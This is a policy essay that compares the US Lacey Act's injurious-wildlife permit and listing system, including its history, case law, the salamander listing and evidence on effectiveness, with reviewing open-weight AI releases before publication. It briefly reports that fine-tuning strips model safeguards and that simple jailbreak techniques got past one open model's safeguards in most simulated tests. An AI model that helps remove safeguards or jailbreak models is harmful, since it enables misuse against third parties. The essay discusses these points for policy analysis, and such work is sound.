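# Permits before introduction: the US injurious-wildlife law as a model for reviewing open-weight AI releases

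## Why compare publishing an AI model with introducing a foreign species?

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *What We Do* defines an invasive species as a plant or animal that has reached a new area and does or could do harm there. The oldest national law against invasive species in the United States is a provision of the Lacey Act of 1900, 18 U.S.C. 42. It lets the Secretary of the Interior list wild animals as "injurious", meaning harmful to people, to agriculture, horticulture or forestry, or to the country's wildlife. Nobody may import a listed animal without a permit from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which keeps the list. The part of the Lacey Act that deals with trafficking in illegally taken wildlife is a separate statute.

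Governments now face a somewhat similar decision about artificial intelligence. Some developers publish AI models as files that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies. A government that wants to review such models has to decide whether to act before or after publication, and whether to block particular models or require approval for all of them. Wildlife regulators have been making similar choices for more than a century.

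### Models as files

AI models like those behind chatbots and coding tools depend on weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training takes a great deal of computing, but it produces a file that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer has published that file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Without these, outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it.

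A hosted model stays on its developer's or another provider's servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the provider can monitor their use, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. A model can also start as hosted and later become open. Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on time. For twelve days Moonshot could have ended all use of the model by switching off its own servers, but it lost that ability when it released the weights.

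People who hold the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, alters a model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A company might use it to adapt a model to its own documents. Others use it to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, concluded that this takes fewer resources and less technical knowledge than training a new model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

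A developer that regrets a release can take down its download page and publish a better version, but it cannot withdraw the copies that others have made. The NTIA judged that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights, or of other digital data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which delegations from some 30 countries contributed, likewise says there is no way to roll back every existing copy. Licence terms do little to control how people use those copies. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

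### How close open models are to the best closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in overall ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured the lag by finding the day a closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is greater. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

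The best open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rank GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the strongest open model in that field. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so Lee and Barry's later, larger figure does not show that the gap has started to grow.

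Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists versions of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. A rule that bound only American developers would cover none of these models, which is one reason to look to an import law for guidance.

The gap also bears on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. If a hosted model could already do the same thing three months ago, publication adds less risk now than it would have then. It still adds some, because a hosted model has monitoring and safeguards that the user cannot remove. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their employer, Anthropic, had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could produce complete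 cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, made the comparison of safeguards itself. Outside support for GLM-5.3's strength comes from Lee and Barry's ranking and a US government assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite.

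### How an invasion proceeds

Biologists divide an invasion into three stages: introduction, when the organism arrives; establishment, when it forms a self-sustaining population; and spread, when it expands to new places. Mussels from Eurasia have gone through all three in North America. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), they came in ballast water that ships emptied into the Great Lakes, moved into neighbouring waterways, and then travelled on the hulls of commercial and recreational boats to waters with no connection to the lakes. By 2013 the quagga mussel had spread as far west as Lake Mead in Nevada.

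A foreign species gets harder to control at each stage. An inspector at a port can turn back a shipment, but once a population sustains itself, hunters have to remove animals faster than the animals breed. Florida has been trying to do this with the Burmese python. Stone and Stone (2025), in the law journal article *Python Hunting*, cite research that traces the snakes in the Everglades, most plausibly, to a relatively small number of pets that owners released before 1985. Since 2017 a state programme has paid people an hourly wage to remove them, plus $50 for a python longer than four feet, more for each additional foot, and $200 for an active nest. Stone and Stone still describe the effort as a losing battle. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *About Injurious Wildlife Listing* treats prevention as the only way to avoid the harm completely.

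Prevention is usually cheaper than eradication, but that does not make every preventive rule worth its cost. By the Service's own account only a small percentage of introduced species survive, reproduce and become invasive, so a strict rule also delays or excludes many harmless ones. Suppose that a share *p* of all candidates would cause serious harm (the base rate), that each harmful one would cost *H*, and that a review would catch a fraction *d* of them. Let *c* be the cost of the review per candidate, including delay and the loss of harmless candidates that the reviewers wrongly refuse. The review pays for itself if

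*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

With invented figures of 1% for *p*, 80% for *d* and $100 million for *H*, the review is worth having if it costs less than $800,000 per candidate. If the base rate is one in ten thousand, the limit falls to $8,000.

### Ban lists and approved lists

A ban list allows any species to enter unless the government has listed it. The raccoon dog is on the American list, so an importer needs a permit for it, but an unlisted foreign animal needs no permit under the same law. An approved list is stricter, because it admits only species that the government has assessed and listed. Florida's state law starts from that stricter default. It forbids anyone to import a non-native animal species for sale or use, or to release one, without first getting a permit.

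The Lacey Act's injurious-wildlife provision is now a ban list of almost 800 species, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious list curbs spread of harmful wildlife and diseases they can transmit*. Its permits apply only to animals on that list. The law required a permit for every foreign wild mammal or bird only from 1900 to the late 1940s. That early version and the stricter laws of other jurisdictions are precedents for approving AI models before release, but the present statute is not.

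### Has anyone proposed the Lacey Act as a template for AI?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal to model release rules for open-weight AI on the Lacey Act.

*Python Hunting* comes closest. Stone and Stone urge lawmakers to borrow from invasive-species law, and they summarise the Lacey Act and its import permits. However, their subject is abandoned robots, such as a driverless taxi that keeps collecting fares and buying its own power after its last owner has died or gone bankrupt. They would have governments license inventors, manufacturers ("breeders"), importers and owners, certify each design, tag each risky machine, and collect money in advance for a bounty on strays. They offer no statutory text, and they mention open release only when they remark that some systems may be open-source, so that anyone can make a copy.

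Much of this would not transfer to a model file. Tags and bounties only work if somebody can find and seize the object, and seizing one copy of a model does nothing to the others. Licensing a design before it enters circulation is the part relevant to open weights, and for that Stone and Stone draw more on the approval of aircraft, drugs and medical devices than on wildlife law.

Some writers make the comparison more loosely. DiscoPosse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* compares AI safeguards with the toads that Australian sugar growers imported to eat beetles and that then overran the country, but it does not propose a permit rule. The comparison with the Lacey Act therefore has to draw on primary material, namely the wildlife statutes and their results, and the laws and tests that apply to AI models.

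### Four claims behind the comparison

The case for learning from wildlife law rests on four claims: harm is hard to predict, release is hard to reverse, the releaser does not bear all of the harm, and the harm depends on the place that receives the release. Each claim is plausible for animals but needs some qualification for models.

Whether an animal will do harm often becomes clear only after it has arrived. Stone and Stone suggest that the people who released the first pythons may not have foreseen a problem, since a single snake would be unlikely to find a mate and might soon starve. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that, without systematic evaluation before release, people may notice that an AI model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after others have misused it. They also grant that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, so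 the base rate is unknown. Developers have an advantage over zoologists because they can run thousands of tests on the same file before publishing it, but those tests measure the model as it stands and may be a poor guide to how it will behave after fine-tuning.

Releasing a model looks even harder to reverse than introducing an animal. Killing a python removes that python and its future offspring, but a deleted copy of a model can be downloaded again. However, a model file does not breed or do anything until somebody runs it, and some open-weight models need specialised hardware that few people own. New models also replace old ones in ordinary use, though an attacker can keep using an old one for as long as it works.

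The harm from an invasion falls mostly on people who had no part in it. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Invasive Species and Animal Welfare* recounts that zebra mussels and brown tree snakes have caused power outages, and that sea lampreys caused the collapse of lake trout fisheries in the Great Lakes. Stone and Stone observe that Florida has nobody to sue over the pythons, and that a culprit would need to be very rich to pay. A developer that publishes weights is in a comparable position if a stranger uses an altered copy to attack a hospital. But when developers give models away, most of the benefits also go to other people. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems, and Hedlin points to businesses and researchers who want to adapt a model and keep their data on machines they control. A reviewer who counted only the harm to outsiders would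 refuse too many models.

The receiving place matters because a species that dies out in one habitat can overrun another. Pythons did well in the Everglades thanks to warm weather, plentiful prey and a lack of predators. For a model, the equivalent is the deployment environment, meaning the country, sector, network or class of devices it enters. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The harm depends on how long the update takes to arrive, so a government could reduce the danger by speeding up updates, without restricting the model. The parallel is looser for borders, because a python has to be in Florida to eat rabbits there, but someone can run a model in one country and attack computers in another. A country that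 kept the file out would still be exposed to what people did with it elsewhere.

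## What does the Lacey Act require before a foreign animal may enter the United States?

The Lacey Act now requires an import permit only for species on its ban list, though other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, may impose their own conditions. The original permit rule for mammals and birds was much stricter. In the 1970s, the Interior Department tried to introduce a similar rule that would also have covered fish, reptiles and amphibians.

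### The permit rule of 1900

The Lacey Act came about partly because of English sparrows and European starlings. From the 1850s people had deliberately imported these birds, which displaced native birds and ate crops. John F. Lacey, the Iowa congressman behind the bill, called the sparrow the "rat of the air", as quoted in *Injurious Species Listings Under the Lacey Act* (Alexander, 2013), a legal briefing for Congress.

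The Lacey Act required importers to get a special permit from the Department of Agriculture for any foreign wild mammal or bird. It banned mongooses, fruit bats, English sparrows and starlings entirely, and the Secretary of Agriculture could add other species that would harm agriculture or horticulture. The owner of an illegal import had to pay for its return or destruction. Museum specimens and some cage birds, such as domesticated canaries and parrots, were exempt.

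According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, few foreign wild animals entered the country in those years, and officials documented the ones that did. In August 1929, for example, the airship Graf Zeppelin landed in New Jersey with a gorilla, a chimpanzee and 593 canaries. The permit rule may not be the only reason for the low numbers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Approach to Injurious Wildlife Imports* (1976) notes that animals then travelled by steamship and only healthy ones could withstand the trip, so imports were few and expensive.

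Congress removed the permit rule in 1948, according to *A century of injurious wildlife listing under the Lacey Act* (Jewell 2020), or in 1949, according to Alexander. The Service, where Jewell coordinates the listing programme, thinks Congress probably deleted the clause by accident while adding language about humane shipping conditions. If so, the repeal is not evidence that the permit system had failed. But Congress did not restore the rule when it rewrote the provision in 1960. Alexander notes that it also widened the exemption for parrots, although the general ban they had been exempt from no longer existed.

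The 1960 amendments still form the framework of the law. They let the Secretary of the Interior, who had taken over from the Secretary of Agriculture in 1939, list fish, mollusks, crustaceans, amphibians and reptiles as well as mammals and birds. They also made harm to people, forestry or wildlife a ground for listing. Congress allowed permits for listed species, which until then nobody could import for any purpose. It also took the English sparrow and the starling off the list because they had spread across the country and nobody knew a practical way to control them.

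### The low-risk list of the 1970s

In December 1973 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to replace its list of banned species with a list of "low risk" species that anyone could import freely. Every other species would need a permit, which the Service would grant only for scientific, educational, zoological or medical purposes. The Service's *Petowners Unduly Alarmed Over Proposed Wildlife Import Regulation* (1974) explains that officials had been banning animals only after a bad experience with them, and that some of those mistakes, such as the walking catfish and the giant toad, could not be corrected. At the time, the country was importing nearly a million live birds and mammals and more than 100 million fish a year.

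The plan would have affected some trades much more than others. In *Hearings Set on Importation of Injurious Wildlife* (1974), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service expected imports to fall by about 95% for reptiles, 50% for birds, 45% for mammals and 15% for amphibians. It expected fish imports to fall by only about 3%, but thought the aquarium trade would probably suffer the greatest economic hardship. In August 1974 the agency denied rumours that owners would have to give up every pet except dogs and cats. It repeated its forecasts for birds, mammals and amphibians, but left out the one for reptiles.

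The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Wildlife Regulations Proposed* (1975) announced a revised draft of the rules and listed the objections to the first draft. Some state agencies wanted to keep releasing exotic fish and game animals. Medical researchers worried about their supply of monkeys, and other scientists worried about specimens from abroad. Zoos complained of red tape, amateur reptile and fish keepers expected to lose their hobbies, and pet dealers thought the rules were far too severe. Conservationists and most individual commenters supported the rules, and some wanted stricter ones.

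Bird keepers also fought over what would count as low risk. Watchbird, a magazine for bird keepers, reported that the original list had included only four birds and that the pet industry was negotiating a longer one with the Interior Department. It also supplied a letter that readers could send to ask the Service to add more species and explain how bird keepers could qualify for permits.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service dropped the plan in September 1976. The opposition may have contributed, but the Service blamed a lack of staff and money. Its director, Lynn Greenwalt, said the country needed new legislation to clarify the department's authority over potentially harmful imports. A government that required approval before AI models were released could have the same problem if it didn't pay for reviewers.

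In *New Proposed Injurious Wildlife Regulations* (1977), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service instead proposed a longer ban list, which included vampire bats, cobras, the African clawed frog and 50 species of fish. Alexander's chronology shows no new listing between 1970 and December 1982, so these additions seem to have lapsed too.

### How a species gets onto the ban list

The current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, names only a few animals, including one species of mongoose, fruit bats of the genus *Pteropus*, zebra and quagga mussels, bighead carp and brown tree snakes. Congress can add a species by law, but the Interior Department has added most of the others by regulation.

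The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can begin a listing on its own initiative or in response to an outside petition. It may then publish a request for biological and economic information, though its *Injurious Wildlife Fact Sheet 2007* (2007) says that it may skip this step if information is readily available. Officials then analyze the risk by considering how likely the animal is to escape and establish itself, whether anyone could eradicate it, and how much it would harm people, farming, forestry and endangered species. Alexander points out that these criteria come from informal guidance that the Service never adopted as a regulation. The statute only requires the Secretary to find the species injurious, and sets no threshold for how likely or how large the harm must be.

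If the Service decides to go ahead, it publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comment. It must consider those comments and explain its decision in the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Imports remain legal until then. That delay would matter even more for an AI model, since people could copy the file any number of times while officials were still reading comments.

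Alexander's examples show that the pace has varied widely. The Service banned the walking catfish in 1969, a little over three months after proposing to. In 2002 it banned snakeheads, a group of freshwater fish, ten weeks after proposing to. But a 2002 petition against several Asian carp took five years, and one against the Burmese python took from June 2006 to January 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The America COMPETES Act Amendments to the Lacey Act* (2022) reports scientists' estimates of 14 months to seven years. The snakehead ban can fit that range only if the estimates also count work done before a proposal.

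Procedure explains part of the delay. After 1970, a new environmental law required the Service to study the effects of each listing, until the Department of the Interior (2015) excluded listings from the full review. But Alexander infers from the speed of the snakehead rule that procedure did not hold up the carp listing. Catfish farmers used carp and the pet trade valued pythons, so both proposals had opponents with money at stake.

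### Permits and penalties

A listed animal can still enter for zoological, educational, medical or scientific purposes. Under the statute, the Secretary "shall permit" such imports if the applicant has shown responsibility and if the public interest and health remain protected. Someone who wants to sell the animal as a pet cannot get a permit.

Much of the application concerns containment. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Import/Acquisition/Transport of Injurious Wildlife under the Lacey Act* requires applicants to keep the animal in two separate containment systems at all times and to send photographs and diagrams of both. Applicants must also show that their state allows them to hold the species, or name an official who can confirm that the state requires no authorisation. Importers of live bats need a further permit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Fish of the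 salmon family need a health certificate instead of a Lacey Act permit. Federal agencies may import listed animals for their own use without a Lacey Act permit.

As of July 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service lists the maximum penalty as six months in prison and a fine of $5,000 for an individual or $10,000 for an organisation. The importer or recipient must also pay for the animal's export or destruction. The statute does not specify whether offenders must have known they were breaking the law, and the Congressional Research Service expects a court would have to decide. Fines of this size may deter a pet dealer, but they would hardly deter a company that had spent millions of dollars training an AI model.

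### What the provision leaves out

The Secretary cannot list insects, which Alexander notes make up a large majority of all species. The Secretary also cannot list plants, but can list an animal because it damages vegetation that wildlife depends on. The provision gives the department no authority over imports of plant pests covered by the Federal Plant Pest Act.

The Act also does not authorise anyone to control a harmful species that is already established. The Service can stop further imports of the Burmese python, but it needs separate powers and funding to remove the snakes in Florida. People who already own a listed animal may keep it. A similar law for AI could block later releases, but it would not affect copies of earlier models that people already had.

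### The Zinke decision

The law also has limited force inside the country. Since 1960 it has prohibited shipments of listed animals "between the continental United States, the District of Columbia, Hawaii", Puerto Rico and other US possessions. The continental United States means the 49 states other than Hawaii. The law clearly barred sending a listed snake from Florida to Hawaii without a permit, but it was less clear whether a breeder could send one from Virginia to Maryland.

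The Interior Department originally thought the law allowed people to move listed species between states. In 1974 it assured pet owners that its proposed rules did not apply to interstate transport, except to and from Hawaii. By 1989 the department's Fish and Wildlife Service was treating all interstate transport of listed species as illegal. The United States Association of Reptile Keepers, which represents breeders and sellers, challenged that reading in 2013. Two years later the Service listed the reticulated python and the green anaconda, which some members bred, and the association added both species to its case. The members had acquired their snakes legally, but on the government's reading they could go to prison for sending one to a customer in the next state.

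A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the breeders in April 2017 in *United States Association of Reptile Keepers v. Zinke*. Writing for the court, Srinivasan (2017) relied mainly on the word "between". He reasoned that if an airline cancels flights between California cities and New York, passengers learn nothing about flights from one California city to another. In the same way, a ban on shipments between the continental United States and Hawaii does not apply to shipments among the 49 continental states.

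The government's best counterargument was to ask why Congress would ban shipments from Virginia to the District of Columbia but allow them from Virginia to Maryland. Srinivasan answered that Maryland could pass its own ban, while in 1960 only Congress could pass one for the District. The amendment's history also supported the breeders. The Interior Department had drafted it, and the department's witness told Congress that it was meant to keep mongooses in Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands from reaching the mainland.

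The separate trafficking statute still makes it illegal to move an unlawfully imported animal across state lines. A permit may restrict where its holder takes an animal, and a trip from the lower 48 states to Alaska through Canada counts as an import. States can also ban species themselves, and Srinivasan cites regulations from nine that do. But if an animal entered before its species was listed, or hatched from legally held stock, the injurious-wildlife provision no longer stops its owner from taking it from one continental state to another. An AI law with the same design would cover the import of a Chinese model but not a model that an American company had trained and published at home.

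Members of Congress have tried to reverse the ruling. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed the America COMPETES Act, which would have banned interstate transport of listed species and let the Secretary block imports of a species for up to three years in an emergency. The bill would also have created an approved list. A non-native species could have entered only if people had already imported or transported it in more than minimal quantities during the previous year, or if the Secretary had found that it posed no significant risk of invasiveness.

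The Congressional Research Service records objections much like those of the 1970s. Critics said the approved list might shut out animals that the pet trade, medical researchers and fish farmers needed, and they doubted that the government had the resources and scientific information to assess species. Senator Marco Rubio of Florida introduced similar language again in 2023, according to *Lacey Act Amendments*, an alert to members from USARK, the reptile keepers' association. None of these changes appears in the current U.S. Code.

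### A listing in full: the salamanders

In 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service banned imports of many salamanders that do no harm themselves but can carry *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans*, or Bsal, a skin fungus that is lethal to many other salamanders. According to the Service's *Service adds salamander species to injurious list to prevent introduction of Bsal* (2025), scientists discovered the fungus in 2013 in Europe, where it had devastated fire salamander populations. The United States has 221 native salamander species, more than any other country, and nobody had found Bsal in the wild there. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, had petitioned for restrictions, according to its *U.S. Restricts Salamander Imports to Protect Species From Deadly Disease* (2025).

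The Service cannot list a fungus such as Bsal, or the water and packaging in which its spores might travel, but it can list the animals that carry it. In 1967 it similarly restricted fish of the salmon family because of the diseases they carry. To act before Bsal arrived, the Service used an interim rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. It published the rule on 13 January 2016, and the ban began 15 days later. The ban covered 201 salamander species in 20 genera, or groups of closely related species. It included some species native to the United States because breeders abroad raise them and ship them back.

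The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Salamanders Due to Risk of Salamander Chytrid Fungus* (2025) gives the reasoning and answers comments from three scientific reviewers and the public. The Service listed a whole genus if at least one species in it could carry the fungus and there was no conclusive evidence that the others couldn't carry it. It left out every genus with no tested species.

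One reviewer thought this too lenient because importers might switch to the untested salamanders. The draft economic analysis put the cost of banning all salamanders at $4 million, compared with $3.8 million for the narrower ban. The Service replied that cost had not affected its decision and that it could not list a genus whose risk was unknown. When another reviewer suggested that a few simple tests would have given the rule a firmer basis, the Service answered that it was not a research agency. An untested salamander would have needed a permit under the low-risk plan of the 1970s, but under the ban list it could enter freely. A similar law for AI would allow an untested model to be released without a permit.

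The Service also considered letting in animals with a health certificate, but it doubted the certificates would work. Tests could miss infections, laboratories lacked capacity, there was no standard treatment, and the Service did not have the staff to inspect shipments and interpret results. Some commenters complained that an outright ban removed the industry's incentive to develop better tests. The Service conceded this might be partly true, but it said research on detection and treatment had increased considerably since 2016. It did not rule out accepting certificates if the tests improved.

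The Service took nine years to confirm the interim rule. On 10 January 2025 it finalized the listing of the first 20 genera and added 16 more by a second interim rule, because new studies had found carriers among them. The list now includes 36 genera, with about 426 species. The Service also deleted the 201 species names it had printed in 2016, since biologists keep renaming salamanders and discovering new ones. Any species in a listed genus is now listed automatically, even if nobody had described it when the Service wrote the rule.

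The list also includes hybrids and their offspring, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's notice to importers, *Ban on Importation and Interstate Transport of 36 Genera of Salamanders* (2025). A breeder therefore can't avoid the ban by crossing a listed salamander with an unlisted one.

An importer needs no permit for a dead specimen if chemicals or heat have made any Bsal fungus on it harmless. Eggs, sperm and purified genetic material are also exempt. Frozen specimens still need a permit because one reviewer warned that the fungus might survive freezing. A similar exemption for AI models would require proof that a developer had removed a dangerous ability and that fine-tuning could not restore it.

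People who already own these salamanders may keep them, and within the continental United States they may also breed and sell them. The notice to importers, dated 5 September 2025, seems to be the latest official action on the listing. By then the listings for all 36 genera were in force, although the 16 newer ones were still under an interim rule. The ban applied even to shipments that were only passing through the United States.

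## Did listing keep harmful species out?

Two studies of the injurious-wildlife list came to nearly opposite conclusions. Fowler, Lodge and Hsia called theirs *Failure of the Lacey Act to Protect US Ecosystems against Animal Invasions* (2007). Jewell and Fuller replied in *The unsung success of injurious wildlife listing under the Lacey Act* (2021) that earlier papers had emphasised the failures and ignored many successes. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the list has a good record with animals that were not yet established when they were listed and a poor record with those that were. It is less clear how much of the good record is due to the law.

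### Two ways of keeping score

Fowler and colleagues searched the Federal Register for the history of each listing. They found that the Fish and Wildlife Service took more than three and a half years on average to list an animal after a petition. According to Michigan State University Extension's *The Lacey Act failed to keep Asian carp out*, they also found that half of the listed taxa (species or groups of related species) were already in the United States before the ban, and that most of these kept spreading afterwards. They concluded that Congress would have to revise or replace the law to prevent future invasions.

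Jewell and Fuller examined the 307 species that the government had listed because they might become invasive. Of these, 288 (94%) had not established themselves in the country when they were listed, and none of the 288 has done so since. The other 19 had already established themselves and remain in the country. Jewell and Fuller still rate the listing as effective for about a dozen of the 19, because those species did not spread beyond the states they already occupied.

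The studies differ partly because they count different things. According to the Service's table of dates, *Species Listed as Injurious Wildlife under the Lacey Act*, a 1969 rule covered the whole walking catfish family, about 100 species, and a 2002 rule covered all 28 species of snakehead then recognised. The snakeheads, some of which were already in the country, are one entry in a count of taxa but 28 in a count of species, and most of those 28 have never had a wild population in the United States. Together, the two rules added about 128 species, equal to about 40% of the number Jewell and Fuller studied.

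Neither count covers the harmful animals that nobody listed. Michigan State University Extension compares the 23 taxa then on the list with more than 180 non-native aquatic species established in the Great Lakes alone. *Broken Screens* (Jenkins, Genovese and Ruffler, 2007), a report for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, checked the 2,241 non-native species imported between 2000 and 2004 against international records of invasions and disease, and flagged 302 as risky. Federal agencies had restricted only 34 of the 302, and the Fish and Wildlife Service only 18. The check took about four months and cost less than $30,000.

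Some of the people involved had a stake in the answer or worked together. Jewell was assessing her own programme, and Fuller used to lead a federal programme that tracks non-native aquatic species. On the other side, Fowler and Lodge reviewed *Broken Screens* before publication, so its estimate that a listing typically takes four years may not be independent of their work.

### What zero out of 288 implies

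Jewell and Fuller acknowledge that factors other than the law may have helped keep the 288 species out. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service goes further in *New Studies Show Injurious Listings Protect Native Wildlife* (2021), calling early listing 100% effective. But Jewell and Fuller's study has no comparison group of similar species that the government left off the list.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, without a listing, each of the 288 species would have had the same chance *q* of establishing itself during the period of the study. Suppose also that the species are independent, so that the arrival of one makes the arrival of another neither more nor less likely. The expected number of invasions is then 288 × *q*. If listing had no effect at all, the chance of seeing no invasions would be

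(1 − *q*)^288.

| Chance that each species establishes itself without a listing | Invasions expected among 288 species | Chance of no invasions if listing has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4 | less than 0.0001% |
| 2% | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 75% |

If the invasion rate without the law were 2%, luck would be a poor explanation for the absence of invasions, and the listings probably prevented several. If the rate were 0.5%, there would be no invasions about a quarter of the time even if the law did nothing, and a perfect law would have prevented only one or two.

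Nobody knows how likely a listed species would have been to establish itself in the United States without a ban, and the chance surely differs between species. The Service picked many of these animals because they had invaded other countries, which suggests a higher chance. But they would also have had to reach this country. If one species in twenty would have reached the wild here without a ban, and one in ten of those had then established itself, the overall chance would be 0.5%.

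Documents from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service suggest that many of the listed species were unlikely to arrive. In 2016 the Service listed ten fish and a crayfish, which *11 freshwater species* describes as absent from US trade or nearly so. The Service noted in an economic analysis of that rule that people had introduced two of the fish, the crucian carp and the Nile perch, in earlier decades, and that both had died out without a ban. A third, the zander, had established itself in a single lake in North Dakota. Listing whole families probably also lowers the average chance that a listed species would establish itself. Nine of the 28 snakeheads are strictly tropical and could survive only in places such as southern Florida, Hawaii and some hot springs.

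The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Related species often come through the same trade and need the same climate, so whatever keeps one out may keep out the others. As an extreme example, suppose the 288 species fell into 30 groups of similar size, and the species in each group had a 2% chance of all establishing themselves and otherwise all failed. The expected number of invasions would still be about six, but the chance of none would rise from 0.3% to 55%. Unequal chances among species would not make zero invasions more likely than the table shows, as long as the species are independent and the average chance stays the same.

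Another problem is that Jewell and Fuller could follow the species listed in 2016 for only about five years, and evidence that a species is breeding can take longer than that to find. Burmese pythons were living in Everglades National Park by the 1990s, but Alexander reports that scientists did not find the first nests until 2006.

There is some evidence that bans reduce imports, which is how they are supposed to prevent invasions. A US Geological Survey study cited by the US Fish and Wildlife Service found that the 2016 salamander listing reduced salamander imports and therefore the risk of bringing in the Bsal fungus. The Service argues that making an import illegal immediately discourages the market for it. That could matter even for a species that is little traded today and looks unimportant to a regulator, because trade can grow within a few years. Importers brought in 372 individually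 counted snakeheads in 1997 and 20,547 in 2001.

### Bans that came too late

Congress banned imports of starlings in 1900, but people had already released the birds in the United States, and the ban could not stop them from spreading across the country. Alexander notes that when Congress gave up and delisted the starling in 1960, a group of mynas that the Service had banned in 1952 also disappeared from the list, although nobody seems to have decided to remove them. The European hare dropped off the list in a similar way in 1965, when officials rewrote the entry for European rabbits and hares under the name of a genus that does not include the hare.

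Importers legally brought two species of Asian carp, bighead and silver, to the United States in the 1970s to raise as food and to control plankton in fish ponds and sewage lagoons. Within ten years the fish had escaped into the Mississippi basin and other large rivers, and by 2013 they lived in 23 states. The Service did not receive the petition to ban them until October 2002. It banned the silver carp in July 2007, and Congress banned the bighead carp in December 2010. A faster decision might have stopped some later shipments, but the carp had been in the rivers for about two decades before anyone filed the petition.

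The Burmese python followed much the same course. The Service received a petition in June 2006, the year scientists found the first nests. It asked the public for information in January 2008, proposed a ban in March 2010 and issued it in January 2012. By then park staff and others had removed most of the 1,950 pythons the National Park Service counted in and around the Everglades between 2000 and 2012. Researchers who drove through the park at night saw over 98% fewer raccoons than before and no rabbits.

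The python ban was partly forward-looking. The Service used the same rule to list three other large constrictors, and it listed four more in 2015. Jewell and Fuller argue that a listing should not count as a failure merely because the best-known species had already become established.

The Service's table gives the dates for eight new listings that it made by regulation between 1982 and early 2012:

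| Animals | Proposed | Final rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon dog | May 1982 | December 1982 | 7 months |
| Mitten crabs | November 1988 | May 1989 | 6 months |
| Brown tree snake | January 1990 | April 1990 | 3 months |
| Brushtail possum | November 1999 | June 2002 | 2 years 7 months |
| Snakeheads | July 2002 | October 2002 | 10 weeks |
| Black carp | July 2002 | October 2007 | 5 years 3 months |
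| Silver and largescale silver carp | September 2006 | July 2007 | 10 months |
| Burmese python and three other constrictors | March 2010 | January 2012 | 1 year 10 months |

The median is about eight and a half months, much shorter than the average Fowler and colleagues found. They counted from the petition, and the Service can take a long time to act on one. It took almost four years to propose a rule after the python petition. Even eight and a half months would be slow for AI, where the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

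The table also shows that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's speed varied under the same law. It proposed to ban black carp four days after it proposed to ban snakeheads, but took five years longer to finish. Catfish farmers opposed the carp ban, while opposition to the snakehead ban was less organised. The Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Snakeheads (family Channidae)* (2002) reports 453 comments on the proposal, of which 386 were irrelevant or insignificant, including 353 e-mails sent in error. Of the rest, 34 supported the ban and 32 opposed it. Three commenters said the ban would not harm the aquarium industry much.

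### Mussels that nobody meant to import

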